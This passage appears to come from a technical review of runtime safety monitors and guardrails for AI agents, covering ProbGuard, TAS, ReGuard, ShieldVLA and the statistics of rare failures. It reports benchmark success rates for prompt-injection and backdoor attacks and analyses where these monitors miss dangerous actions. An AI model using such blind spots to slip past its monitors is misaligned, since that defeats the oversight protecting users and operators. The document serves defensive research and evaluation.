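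The software also has to read the facts correctly in every session. A program can check write access directly, but some facts require judgement. *MENTOR* uses a language model to turn the task description and tool outputs into the events that its rules refer to. In one of Ray's examples, an assistant must not e-mail personal data to unapproved recipients, and only a fallible judge can decide whether a message contains such data. If the judge is wrong, the shield looks up the wrong state and may permit a harmful call. The bound accounts for these mistakes only if the transition model includes them.

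### Rare harms and long sessions

Estimation errors add up over a session. Baheri and Wei show that if every row the agent can visit meets its data budget, the certified bound exceeds the true worst case by at most *T*β, where β is the largest radius among those rows. This limit grows with *T*, so it soon becomes useless as sessions get longer.

If a call could cause harm but hasn't done so in 100,000 observations, the constants from the three-call example give an upper bound of 0.0047 on the probability of harm per call. Over 500 such calls, the bound rises to about 90 percent. The operator would need more than five billion observations without harm to lower the 500-call bound to 1 percent.

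Much of that number comes from the choice of inequality. The L1 radius is the same whether an outcome happens half the time or has never happened. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are much narrower for very rare events. For independent trials at the same confidence level, about 218,000 observations without harm would give the same 1 percent bound, roughly 25,000 times fewer than the L1 radius requires. For long sessions, a narrower interval looks like the most useful improvement to the method.

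Even the smaller number may be unattainable for calls that people rarely make. A rarely used call that could cause harm has a vacuous row, so the shield may have to forbid it, even for legitimate uses, until somebody has collected enough observations. If the call is dangerous, collecting them causes harm. In the three-call example, a log of 100,000 writes with a 2 percent harm rate would contain about 2,000 irreversible accidents. An operator could accept those accidents in a simulator but not in production, and a simulator's probabilities may differ from those of the real tools.

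The number of rows grows quickly too. Baheri and Wei's grid has 40 safe cells and a horizon of 16 calls, and their file system has 96 combinations of state and call and a horizon of ten calls. A system with 20 true-or-false facts and 40 call types could have about 42 million rows. Most would be empty in any realistic log, though a well-chosen shield might make many of them impossible to reach. Baheri and Wei report that building a shield took a few seconds in their environments, and they haven't tested the method on anything larger.

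A bound that covers every permitted controller can also be far above the risk of the one in use. On the grid, the certified bound was 7.2 percent, while the competent controller's measured rate rounded to zero. If an operator plans to run one model on familiar tasks for months, enforcing the bound may block useful calls because of behaviour that the model almost never shows.

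## Risk forecasts from models of one agent's behaviour

An operator who plans to run one known agent may care more about what that agent tends to do than about the worst permitted controller. Logs of the agent's sessions can help forecast its behaviour on similar tasks, because they record its usual actions as well as the tools' responses. The forecast is not a bound over all controllers, and it can be badly wrong for another model with the same tools.

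Suppose a controller π makes call *a* in state *s* with probability π(*a* | *s*). The probability of moving from *s* to *s*′ is then

$$P_\pi(s'\mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

A model that contains only the left-hand probabilities is a Markov chain. It has no choices, so computing a reach probability takes no maximum, but its probabilities combine the agent's behaviour with that of its tools. In the file-deletion example, a deletion takes effect with probability 0.88. If an agent with write access tries to delete without asking in 1 percent of its steps, the chain's probability of harm per step from that state is 0.0088. With the same tools, an agent that tries it in 80 percent of its steps has a probability of 0.704.

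### From logged sessions to an alarm

ProbGuard is a runtime monitor for language agents, first posted in 2025 under the name Pro2Guard and revised in 2026. It learns a Markov chain from an agent's past sessions and uses the chain to warn of violations before they happen. An engineer picks the predicates, which are true-or-false facts that matter for safety, and the software turns each logged session (a trace) into a sequence of abstract states. It then counts how often one state followed another.

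One of its examples is a household robot that must never stay out of the kitchen beyond a time limit while the stove is on. Three predicates are enough: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and the time limit has passed. Suppose the logs show that an agent in the kitchen with the stove on next switches it off and finishes in 70 percent of cases, and walks out in the other 30 percent. Once out, it returns in time half of the time and otherwise exceeds the limit. Write *v* for the probability of staying safe from each state. Then

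$$v_{\text{kitchen}}=0.7+0.3\,v_{\text{away}},\qquad v_{\text{away}}=0.5\,v_{\text{kitchen}},$$

which gives 0.82 in the kitchen and 0.41 outside it.

The monitor intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ. At θ = 0.7, it would intervene as soon as the agent left the kitchen, but not before. At θ = 0.9, it would intervene whenever the stove was on, making it hard for the agent to cook. The monitor can stop the session, or re-prompt the model with a description of the danger and let it choose again. Because the chain doesn't change during a session, the software can compute the probabilities in advance. Looking one up took under 50 milliseconds for chains of up to 32 states.

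Plain counting gives a probability of zero to anything the logs don't contain. ProbGuard can use Laplace smoothing, which adds a small constant to the count of every transition that the engineer has marked as possible. If the agent returned in time on all 30 logged occasions, a constant of 1 gives lateness a probability of 1/32, or 3.1 percent. This estimate isn't an upper limit, because 30 independent successes are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 9.5 percent.

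### Household robots and simulated cars

The household tests used an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in a simulated home, where unsafe acts included putting metal objects in a microwave. The developers learned each task's chain from 30 traces. The table gives average results. A task counts as completed if the agent reached its goal, even if it acted unsafely on the way.

| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
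|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60 percent, but the agent finished only about one task in ten. Re-prompting reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 percent and kept 80.4 percent of completions. Dantas and colleagues cite the 65.37 percent figure as an example of what runtime monitoring can achieve, and they give seven of their review's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating.

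Forecasting did not always beat simpler rules. The 2025 version compared ProbGuard with AgentSpec, which enforces handwritten rules when a violation is imminent. AgentSpec reduced unsafe runs to 19.79 percent with no loss of completed tasks, while ProbGuard's stop mode at θ = 0.5 had more unsafe runs and completed fewer tasks.

If the chain were exact and stopping were always safe, stop mode would limit the risk of a whole session to 1 − θ. A session that started with a higher predicted risk would end at once, and stopping other sessions early could not raise their risk. All four stop settings stayed within that limit on average. Re-prompting does not have this guarantee, because an agent that has just read a warning no longer behaves like the agent in the logs. At θ = 0.9, re-prompting had an unsafe rate of 14.07 percent, above the 10 percent that a reader might expect from the threshold.

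For the driving tests, the developers connected ProbGuard to Apollo, an open-source driving platform, and simulated traffic situations that could lead to collisions or breaches of traffic law. They also ran it on safe drives in six kinds of situation to count false alarms. ProbGuard raised no false alarms at θ = 0.3, but it flagged 75 percent of the safe drives at θ = 0.5 and all of them at θ = 0.7. The 2026 version reports warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold without false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds ahead at stricter thresholds.

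It is doubtful that the monitor can give 15.84 seconds of warning without false alarms. In the 2025 results, it gave that warning when it reacted to a predicted risk of 30 percent, but it missed the same violation when it waited for 70 percent. A threshold of θ = 0.3 on the probability of staying safe corresponds to a predicted risk of 70 percent, so the two accounts conflict unless the developers changed the underlying model between versions.

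The predicted risks show why false alarms are hard to avoid. In a left-turn test, the chain's predicted collision risk was 41.58 percent for a moving car with nobody ahead, 47.15 percent for a nearly stationary one, and 56.78 percent for a moving car with a vehicle ahead that had priority. A monitor raises an alarm in all three states at θ = 0.7 and in none of them at θ = 0.3.

Neither set of tests involved an agent that works with files, e-mail or databases. The developers left out office assistants in 2025 because they considered the benchmarks for them less random than physical environments, and violations therefore easier to predict. They may be right about the benchmarks, but the method's value for software agents remains untested.

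### How many traces a forecast needs

With an error of at most 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the developers put the requirement for a single reachability query at 185 to 1,016 traces. The lower figure matches a standard inequality for estimating one unknown proportion to within ε:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}=\frac{\ln 40}{0.02}\approx 184.4.$$

If every logged session runs to its end, a chain fitted by plain counting gives a violation probability for the starting state that exactly equals the share of logged sessions that ended in a violation. For that state, the chain is no more informative than a tally. The chain is useful because it also gives estimates for states in the middle of a session, but these rest on the traces that passed through each state, which may be very few.

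The experiments used 30 traces per task or scenario. By the same formula, 30 traces guarantee an error of no more than about 0.25, so a predicted 80 percent chance of staying safe might be as low as 55 percent. The developers acknowledge that 30 is below their requirement and present the monitor as effective in practice rather than certified.

Even the full requirement of 185 traces would be of little use for irreversible harm. Suppose an operator wants assurance that the risk per session is at most 0.001, and none of the 185 traces contains a violation. The estimate is zero and the permitted error is 0.1, so the risk is probably at most 10 percent, a hundred times the target. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take about 1.8 million traces by the formula above. A sharper inequality that accounts for the observed frequency needs only about 4,900 if none of them contains a violation, but that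 is still far more than 30.

A stronger guarantee would cover every question expressible in CTL, a logic for statements about a system's possible futures, rather than a single query. This guarantee is available for chains learned with smoothing if the engineer's list of possible transitions is right. However, small errors in a chain's transition probabilities can cause large errors in its predictions. For example, if a simulated car has a 0.00001 chance of colliding and the same chance of arriving at each time step, and otherwise keeps driving, half of all trips end in a collision. If the learned chain puts the chance of colliding at 0.000001 and the chance of arriving at 0.000019, each is off by only nine in a million, but the predicted collision risk is 5 percent instead of 50.

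The conditioning number *B* measures this sensitivity. If every transition probability is within some distance of the truth, the predicted risk is within *B* times that distance of the true risk, and the number of samples needed grows with the square of *B*. For the household chains, *B* was between 1 and 481, and the stronger guarantee required between 530 and 100,000 traces. The driving chains stayed in the same state more than 99.9 percent of the time, and with smoothing their *B* was between 10⁷ and 10⁸, which multiplies the sample size by at least 10¹⁴. The developers therefore used plain counting for driving, which treats transitions absent from the traces as impossible, and accepted a guarantee on only a single query.

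All of these sample sizes assume that the predicates capture the facts that affect the risk. If a monitor for the file agent left out the confirmation fact, and half of the logged sessions with write access ended in a forbidden deletion, the chain would predict a 50 percent risk whenever the agent had write access. At θ = 0.3, the monitor would never intervene. More traces would only make the 50 percent estimate more precise. The ProbGuard paper states that its error limits do not cover an inadequate abstraction.

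### A budget for the costliest outcomes

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, dispense with a learned chain and sample the agent's possible next steps while it works. Their system, TAS, gives each step a cost and each session a budget that all its steps share. The state consists of the user's request, everything observed so far and the cost accumulated so far, *C*ₜ, so the remaining budget is

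$$B_t=\mathcal{B}-C_t.$$

TAS calculates the cost of a step by combining a rule-based risk score with one from a language model, GPT-5 mini. The rules sort each call into one of four risk levels, with base costs from 0.5 to 12, and multiply the base cost by factors for irreversible effects, outside recipients and personal data. By the rules alone, a read-only search rated "low" costs 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and an irreversible call rated "high" costs 6 × 2.2 = 13.2. At those costs, the recommended budget of 20 could cover one such irreversible call but not two. Fifty harmless searches would also use it up, so this budget is a poor fit for sessions of hundreds of calls.

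The amount a call deducts from the budget is not a probability. A call that deducts 13.2 might delete a temporary file or a customer's only backup, and it passes in both cases if enough of the budget remains.

When the agent proposes a call, TAS draws 200 candidate outputs from the model for that step, scores them and looks at the most expensive ones. It uses a spectral risk measure, a weighted average of costs in which worse outcomes count for more:

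$$M_\sigma(C)=\int_{\alpha}^{1}\sigma(u)\,F_C^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

Here *F*⁻¹(*u*) is the cost that a share *u* of outcomes do not exceed, and the tail begins at α. The weights σ(*u*) rise with *u* and integrate to 1. With equal weights, the measure becomes conditional value at risk. Pan and colleagues set α to 0.95 and make the weights proportional to *e*ᵘ. Since *e*¹ is only 5 percent larger than *e*^0.95, the weights are nearly equal, and the result can exceed the plain average of the tail samples by at most about 2.5 percent.

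TAS allows a call if its estimated tail risk is no higher than the remaining budget, and ends the session after the call if the two are equal. If the risk is higher, TAS rejects the call, returns to the state before the proposal and asks for a different action. After a set number of failed retries, three for example, it gives a fixed safe answer and stops. Rolling back restores the agent's record of the session, not the outside world, so it protects against irreversible harm only if TAS checks the call before the tool runs.

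### Eleven samples from the tail

TAS estimates tail risk from only the 11 highest of 200 sampled costs. Under the published rules, a single step can have a cost of at most 120.8. Suppose a call has this maximum cost with probability 0.01 and otherwise a cost near zero. Its true tail risk is about 24.7, above the full budget of 20, so TAS should reject it. But one maximum-cost sample raises the estimate only to about 11.3, and it takes two to exceed the budget. TAS would draw fewer than two in 200 samples, and so wrongly allow the call, about 40 percent of the time.

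Retries make this worse. If an agent can retry three times and answers each rejection with an equally risky proposal, the chance that at least one of its four proposals passes is about 87 percent.

Averaging over the worst 5 percent of outcomes largely hides a disaster that happens one time in a thousand. If the same outcome has a probability of 0.001, 200 samples miss it 82 percent of the time. Even with perfect knowledge of the distribution, TAS would not reject the call, because the true tail risk is only about 2.5, well within the budget. An operator could move α closer to 1, but would then need many more samples to have any in the tail.

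The samples also come from the language model, so they show how its output might vary but not how a tool might fail. If a backup service loses data once in ten thousand requests, sampling more text from the model will not reveal that failure.

In experiments with GPT-4o under one kind of attack, raising the number of samples per step from 1 to 200 reduced the attack success rate from 68.50 percent to 40.35 percent. The rate kept falling as Pan and colleagues raised the number to 1,000, which suggests that the estimates had not settled at 200.

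### Safe steps and an unsafe session

The stated aim of TAS is to keep the tail risk of the whole session's cost within the budget. What it checks at each step is the tail risk of the next cost alone:

$$M_\sigma(\Delta C_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_{t+1})\le \mathcal{B}-C_t,$$

where *h*ₜ is the state and *a*ₜ₊₁ the proposed call. The step-by-step condition does not imply the condition on the session.

Suppose each call has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 90 and otherwise causes none. The tail risk of one call is about 18.4, which is within a budget of 20. If nothing goes wrong, the budget stays at 20 and the next call passes too. Brahmanage and Kumar's update rule avoids this flaw. Over ten calls, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent. The worst 5 percent of sessions therefore all have a loss of 90, so the session's tail risk is 90, more than four times the budget.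 Better sampling would not help, because this calculation already assumes exact estimates.

Brahmanage and Kumar's rule would need adapting to work with a tail measure. Its shared budget currently limits what an agent can do after serious harm has occurred, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

### Attacks that still succeed

Most of the tests used Agent Security Bench, which includes several kinds of attack. Direct injection puts hostile instructions into the user's prompt, indirect injection puts them into material the agent reads from its tools, and a backdoor attack plants a hidden trigger. The table shows how often attacks succeeded without any defence and with TAS.

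| Model | Direct, none | Direct, TAS | Indirect, none | Indirect, TAS | Backdoor, none | Backdoor, TAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 87.75% | 43.50% | 45.50% | 13.95% | 57.00% | 15.00% |
| Qwen2 72B | 94.50% | 48.35% | 23.75% | 17.05% | 96.50% | 43.25% |
| GPT-4o | 55.50% | 40.35% | 62.00% | 45.65% | 100.00% | 42.75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.80% | 48.40% | 63.15% | 42.25% | 87.25% | 39.75% |

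TAS lowered the attack success rate in every column and did not reduce average performance on tasks without an attack. But on average, 45 percent of direct injections, 30 percent of indirect injections and 35 percent of backdoor attacks still succeeded. By these figures, the average reduction for indirect injection is 39 percent, although the paper's text gives 70.25 percent.

Results were better on AgentDojo, another benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. With GPT-4o, attack success fell from 47.51 to 3.93 percent and the share of tasks completed rose from 56.74 to 63.32 percent. With GPT-5.2, attack success fell from 6.78 to 1.36 percent. In these tests, the defended agent used 2.34 times as much computation as an undefended one.

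It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from attention to the tail. When Pan and colleagues replaced the tail measure with a plain average, direct injections against GPT-4o succeeded 71.75 percent of the time, more often than with no defence. Removing only the spectral weighting raised the rate from 40.35 to 67.50 percent, although those weights can hardly change the estimate, so the altered versions probably differed from the full system in some other way. Most of the attacks also succeeded against undefended agents in about half of all attempts or more, so a benchmark like this tests resistance to common failures rather than the ability to estimate a one-in-a-thousand loss.

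There is also little evidence on how accurate the cost scores are. Pan and colleagues report a false positive rate of 36.68 percent and a false negative rate of 3.93 percent on AgentDojo. The first figure equals the share of tasks that the agent did not complete, and the second equals the share of attacks that succeeded. Even the undefended agent, which flags nothing, has a "false positive rate" of 43.26 percent. In a separate test, random errors in 10 percent of the scores barely changed how often attacks succeeded, but an attacker would look for calls that the scorer consistently underrates. The scorer's prompt also has an optional field for the attacker's goal, which an operator would not know in advance. If the tests used this field, the results overstate the protection.

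Rejecting individual calls may improve the outcomes of whole tasks less than these rates suggest. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which software blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions by agents carrying out transactions. In most settings, fewer than 5 percent of tasks still ended both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes.

### When somebody replaces the model

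Changing the agent's language model immediately makes ProbGuard's chain out of date, and a new prompt or a different mix of tasks can do the same. The predicates and the list of possible transitions can stay, but the probabilities and any error limits computed from the old traces describe the old agent's behaviour. The operator has to record new sessions and fit a new chain. Until then, the old monitor may still raise useful alarms, but its percentages have no clear meaning.

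TAS needs no retraining when the agent's model changes, because it samples whichever model is running, and the cost rules and budget carry over. But the level of protection depends on the model. With the same settings, indirect injections succeeded in 13.95 percent of attempts with Llama 3 70B and 45.65 percent with GPT-4o. An operator who switches models would have to repeat the attack tests and perhaps choose a new budget. Replacing GPT-5 mini as the scorer would change the costs even if the agent stayed the same.

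A risk forecast can be less restrictive than a shield certified from logs because it takes the agent's usual behaviour into account, but it is valid only while that behaviour stays the same. The shield needs no new data when only the agent's language model changes.

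## Learned reachability values and recovery actions

The shields and monitors described so far mostly respond to danger by stopping the agent or asking it for a different call. Stopping the agent doesn't help when the environment keeps moving, as when a car is approaching an obstacle. Control engineers use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to check whether there is still time to avoid a failure, and which action avoids it. The name comes from a partial differential equation for systems that change continuously. Agents act in steps, so the discrete-time form applies to them.

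### The smallest margin along a trajectory

The method starts from a margin function ℓ(*s*), which measures how far state *s* is from failure. The margin is negative in the unsafe set and zero or positive everywhere else. For a car, it may be the distance to the nearest obstacle, and for a shopping agent, the money left in the budget. The margin distinguishes safe states that are close to failure from those that are far from it, whereas a measure of violations is zero in every safe state.

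A trajectory is only as safe as its worst moment, so its score is the smallest margin along it. The safety value of a state is the best score that any controller can achieve from there:

$$V(s)=\max_\pi\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t).$$

If this value is negative, failure is unavoidable. In a deterministic system, as Wang and colleagues explain, it obeys a Bellman equation, which links the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

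$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\},$$

where *s*′ is the state that action *a* leads to. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds where this equation takes a minimum. Its value is the current reward plus the best value available next.

Suppose a shopping agent has 5 dollars left, then 2, and then overspends by 1. Working backwards from the last step gives both values.

| Step | Margin | Smallest margin from here on | Sum of margins from here on |
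|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | min(2, −1) = −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 1 | 5 | min(5, −1) = −1 | 5 + 1 = 6 |

With the minimum, the value at step 1 is −1, the same as the margin at the failure, whereas in a sum the earlier margins outweigh the failure. If the agent can also stop buying at step 2 and keep its 2 dollars, the value there becomes min(2, max(−1, 2)) = 2, and the value at step 1 is also 2. The first purchase was therefore safe, and the mistake was the last purchase. A sum can even be higher for overspending than for stopping. If a refund of 10 dollars follows the overspending, the margins are 5, 2, −1 and 9, which add up to 15, while stopping gives 5, 2, 2 and 2, which add up to 11.

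A computer can solve the equation on a grid when a few numbers describe the state. Wang and colleagues do this for a car on a race track, where the safe region shrinks as speed rises because a faster car needs more room to turn or stop. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so a grid is useless for something like a text transcript. Researchers instead train a neural network to approximate the value.

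### Monitor, fallback and override

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) applies this idea to language models. Its guardrail, ReGuard, uses the text history as its state. A language model encodes the recent observations and outputs, up to the length of its context window, as a list of numbers, *z*. The margin still depends on outcomes in the world, such as a crash or an overspent budget, rather than on the wording of an output.

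The network learns *Q*(*z*, *a*), the largest minimum margin still achievable after output *a*. This function supplies the three parts of a safety filter. The monitor checks whether *Q* is positive for the agent's proposed output. The fallback action is the output with the highest *Q*. The override rule lets the proposed output through if it passes the check and otherwise replaces it with the fallback. None of this requires access to the agent's weights, so the same filter can be used with different models.

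Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, by trial and error in simulators. They treated each token as an action and used the discounted equation

$$Q(z,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s')+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'}Q(z',a')\Big\}.$$

The discount factor γ makes repeated updates converge, which the original equation does not ensure, but it also changes the resulting values. If the last of the three shopping steps has a value of −1, the first has a value of −0.91 at γ = 0.99 and 2.75 at γ = 0.5. The positive value wrongly marks the first step as safe when failure is already unavoidable.

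At γ = 0.99, the paper's setting, the same error takes more steps to appear. If the margin stays at 5 and then drops to −1, and the controller can't prevent the drop, the value is still positive 19 steps before the failure. A straight run to the goal in the published driving prompt takes 18 steps, so the distortion may matter little there, but it could matter a great deal in a session of 500 calls.

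El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, avoid the wrong sign with another form of discounting. They discount each future margin before taking the minimum, which shrinks a negative margin but never makes it positive. They prove, for deterministic systems, that the resulting equation has exactly one solution and that repeated updates converge to it. But as with discounted costs, a distant failure carries little weight, so a small learning error could hide it.

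### Driving, shopping and giving advice

The driving test has the best reference for comparison. A language model reads a description of a car's position, two obstacles and the edges of the road, and chooses at each step to steer left, steer right or go straight. The training equation for this test has an extra term for reaching the goal. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a "privileged" guardrail, which sees the true physical state, and with five large models that had no special training for the task.

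They also trained two "myopic" controllers, which learn from scores for individual outputs. In the realistic version, a language model judges whether the output will keep the car safe. In the privileged version, the score depends on whether the output matches the privileged guardrail's choice. The table shows how each system did when it drove the car itself. The last two columns give the share of recoverable actions that the monitor rated safe and the share of unrecoverable actions that it rated unsafe.

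| System | Safe arrivals | Failures | Recoverable actions rated safe | Unrecoverable actions rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged guardrail | 85.2% | 13.2% | 100% | 100% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% | 99% | 56% |
| Myopic, privileged score | 81.9% | 16.2% | – | – |
| Myopic, realistic score | 44.4% | 55.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% | 2% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% | 0% | 1% |
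| GPT-4o mini | 23.4% | 70.2% | 25% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8% | 76.8% | 95% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 22.3% | 72.5% | 52% | 58% |

ReGuard, with only a billion parameters, drove far better than the large untrained models. The two myopic results explain part of the difference. Scoring single outputs works well when the score already accounts for long-term consequences, and poorly when the score is a language model's estimate.

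In the shopping test, the guardrail had to bring a cart under a 50-dollar budget before checkout by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without any training for the task. The untrained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters succeeded with five, four and five carts, respectively. Eight carts are too few to support a safety claim. Even if they were a random sample, one failure in eight would give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.3 to 53 percent for the failure rate.

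In the third test, ReGuard wrote a sentence of advice to a language model that simulated a driver and chose how to steer. When ReGuard gave advice at every step, failures fell from 16.6 to 15.1 percent compared with the untrained version of the same model. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, they fell from 56.7 to 46.5 percent. When ReGuard gave advice only in dangerous moments, failures fell from 54.7 percent for the ordinary driver alone to 25.4 percent, although the guardrail still intervened in 62.1 percent of steps. The prompt already contained the correct steering action, computed by the privileged guardrail, so this test measures whether ReGuard can persuade a driver and doesn't show whether it can work out what is safe.

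### When refusal causes the harm

Pandya and colleagues argue that a guardrail that only refuses leaves open the hardest question, which is what to do next. In another driving experiment that supports their argument, they placed the same ReGuard model, without retraining, around three open language models of increasing size. ReGuard produced the highest rate of safe arrivals with each model.

For comparison, they trained a monitor in the style of Llama Guard, a classifier that flags unsafe text, to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever the monitor predicted a crash, while a real car would still be on the road. The car arrived safely no more often with the monitor than with no guardrail.

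Adding a recovery controller to this monitor didn't help much, even with the myopic controller that had driven almost as well as the privileged guardrail. The monitor checked only one step ahead, so its warnings often came too late for the car to recover. A monitor has to warn while the available fallback can still work, which is a good reason to train the monitor and fallback together.

The certified shields computed from logs assume that halting is safe. Halting is unsafe in the shopping test, because checkout happens after a fixed number of steps whether or not the agent acts. An agent that opens a firewall for maintenance and then halts would also leave the system exposed. A recovery action is useful in such cases.

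But a recovery action is also a tool call, and a mistaken one could delete the wrong file, whereas a mistaken refusal usually leaves one task unfinished. It would be sensible to require recovery calls to pass the same certified shield as any other call.

### Why a learned value is not a certificate

Pandya and colleagues say that ReGuard has no formal guarantee, and in their driving results the monitor rated 44 percent of unrecoverable actions as safe. It was much better at judging whether a state had any safe action left, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.99 against the privileged monitor. They conclude that the learned value overestimates what the fallback can do.

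A safety margin can help account for errors in the learned values. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses a filter that allows a robot's proposed action only if the action's learned value is at least some small positive number ε. Otherwise, it looks for the closest alternative that passes. This guarantees safety only if ε exceeds the network's largest error anywhere the robot might go, and nobody knows that error. Pandya and colleagues suggest that conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set statistical error limits, could provide guarantees after training.

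Errors are likely to be largest where training data are sparse. The driving track always had the same two obstacles in the same places, so the results provide little evidence about other layouts. Tabbara and colleagues train their filter on restrictions written in ordinary language, and report only partial transfer to restrictions that were not in the training data. Rare failures are a particular problem because the network has to visit states close to failure to learn where the boundary lies. It can do this easily in a simulator, but Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many kinds of agent lack a simulator with reliable safety signals.

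A separate problem is that Pandya and colleagues' safety equation averages over the possible values when the next observation is uncertain. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 in nine cases out of ten and to a state worth −1 in the other. The average is 8.9, so the action looks safe even though it leads to certain failure a tenth of the time. The average here stays positive until the chance of failure reaches about 91 percent. A robust version would use the worst value, −1, and reject the action. The simulated car moved deterministically, so its physics did not test this weakness, but software tools can time out, return stale data or fail halfway.

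The text history can also be ambiguous, because one transcript may fit several real situations. For example, a backup may still exist, or somebody may have deleted it. Pandya and colleagues note that a robust version would require every such situation to be safe. For simplicity, they treat the transcript as if it identified just one.

Even an exact reachability value applies only to the best available controller. For a safety bound to hold for every controller that the software permits, the filter would have to block every action that leads out of the safe set, and ReGuard's monitor misses many of those actions.

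### Reachability signals compared with cost signals

Learned reachability values may be a better training signal than accumulated cost, even without a certificate. Two papers from 2026 test this on simulated robots, with mixed results.

Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, train a network to predict the first violation under the current controller. If τ is the number of steps until that violation, the target is

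$$V_{\text{reach}}(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\tau}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{a violation occurs before the session ends}\}\big].$$

A low value can mean that a violation is unlikely or merely that it is far off. Training subtracts a multiple of this value from the reward at each step. The multiple rises when the actual cost per session is over budget and falls when it is under.

In a controlled comparison on three tasks, Simsir and colleagues replaced the reachability signal with an ordinary estimate of discounted cost. On an obstacle course for a simulated car, the cost signal led to lower rewards and more violations. On a task that involves moving in a circle, rewards were similar, but the reachability signal led to fewer violations late in training. On a running task, the reachability signal gave the lowest cost but reduced the reward. They suggest that the reachability signal helps most when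 a controller can predict a violation and avoid it, and less when unsafe behaviour continues for many steps.

The full method was tested on ten tasks. It earned more reward and took fewer unsafe steps than every other method on the two circle tasks, but other methods did better on two of the six locomotion tasks. The target allowed 25 unsafe steps per session, so a controller could meet it while breaking the safety rule many times.

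The comparison also provides little evidence about irreversible harm, which is counted only once. If such a harm costs 1, its discounted cost is the average of γ^τ, which is also what the reachability network predicts, so the two signals are identical when they use the same discount factor. Any advantage in these experiments must therefore come from how the signals treat repeated violations.

Tayal and Nambi (2026) use a margin instead in *ShieldVLA*. They fine-tune vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. For each training example, they train the controller only for reward if a learned reachability value is above a threshold, and otherwise only to increase the safety value. After training, the robot runs without a separate shield.

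The main baselines were SafeVLA, which limits expected cumulative cost, and VisionCBF, a safety method based on control theory. A run counted as a success only if the robot reached its goal without any violation.

| Task | Success, SafeVLA | Success, ShieldVLA | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, VisionCBF | Cost, ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Small wheeled robot | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 12.1 | 6.90 |
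| Household navigation | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.22 | 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 6.34 | 5.50 |
| Robot arm | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 6.8 | 3.50 |

ShieldVLA improved on SafeVLA in every row. VisionCBF had the lowest cost in household navigation but succeeded in only 24 percent of runs there. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57 percent compared with SafeVLA. The figures in the table give 47 percent if each task counts equally and 55 percent if the costs are first added across tasks.

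These results don't isolate the effect of the reachability signal, because the two methods also use it differently in training. A narrower test on the small wheeled robot changed only how the learned value was used. Using it as a penalty on the reward gave 33 percent success and a cost of 7.80, while using it to choose the training goal gave 54 percent success and a cost of 6.90. Much of the gain in success therefore seems to come from separating the two training goals.

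Tayal and Nambi normally used a graded margin based on a vision model's ratings of how dangerous each image looked. When they replaced it with a simple signal for collision or no collision, the robot arm's cost fell from 3.50 to 1.20, but its success rate fell from 45 to 25 percent. Cost and success also both fell for the wheeled robot, while both rose in household fetching. An operator who cared mainly about preventing collisions might have preferred the simple signal in two of the four environments tested.

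Neither paper tests an agent that calls software tools, and the results may not carry over. A car's margin gives warning because the car approaches an obstacle gradually, whereas a single call can delete an intact database. An engineer could define the margin as the number of further calls needed to cause harm, which is two for the file agent at the start and one once it has write access. But with so few facts, the engineer can use the exact recursion and doesn't need to learn a value. Learned reachability would be more useful where danger depends on the content of a long transcript that nobody has reduced to a few facts, though its errors would also be hardest to measure there.

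## What sampled sessions can show about rare failures

An operator can also estimate an agent's risk by running complete sessions and counting how many end in harm. Each session is recorded only as harmful or not, so this method doesn't require a model of the agent's tools or choices, an abstract state, the Markov property or a list of possible outcomes. The estimate applies only to the tested agent on tasks like those in the test, not to other controllers.

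### Zero failures in *n* sessions

Suppose that every session ends in harm with the same unknown probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* sessions all end safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high risk makes such a clean sheet unlikely, so the upper limit at confidence 1 − δ is the risk at which a clean sheet has a probability of exactly δ:

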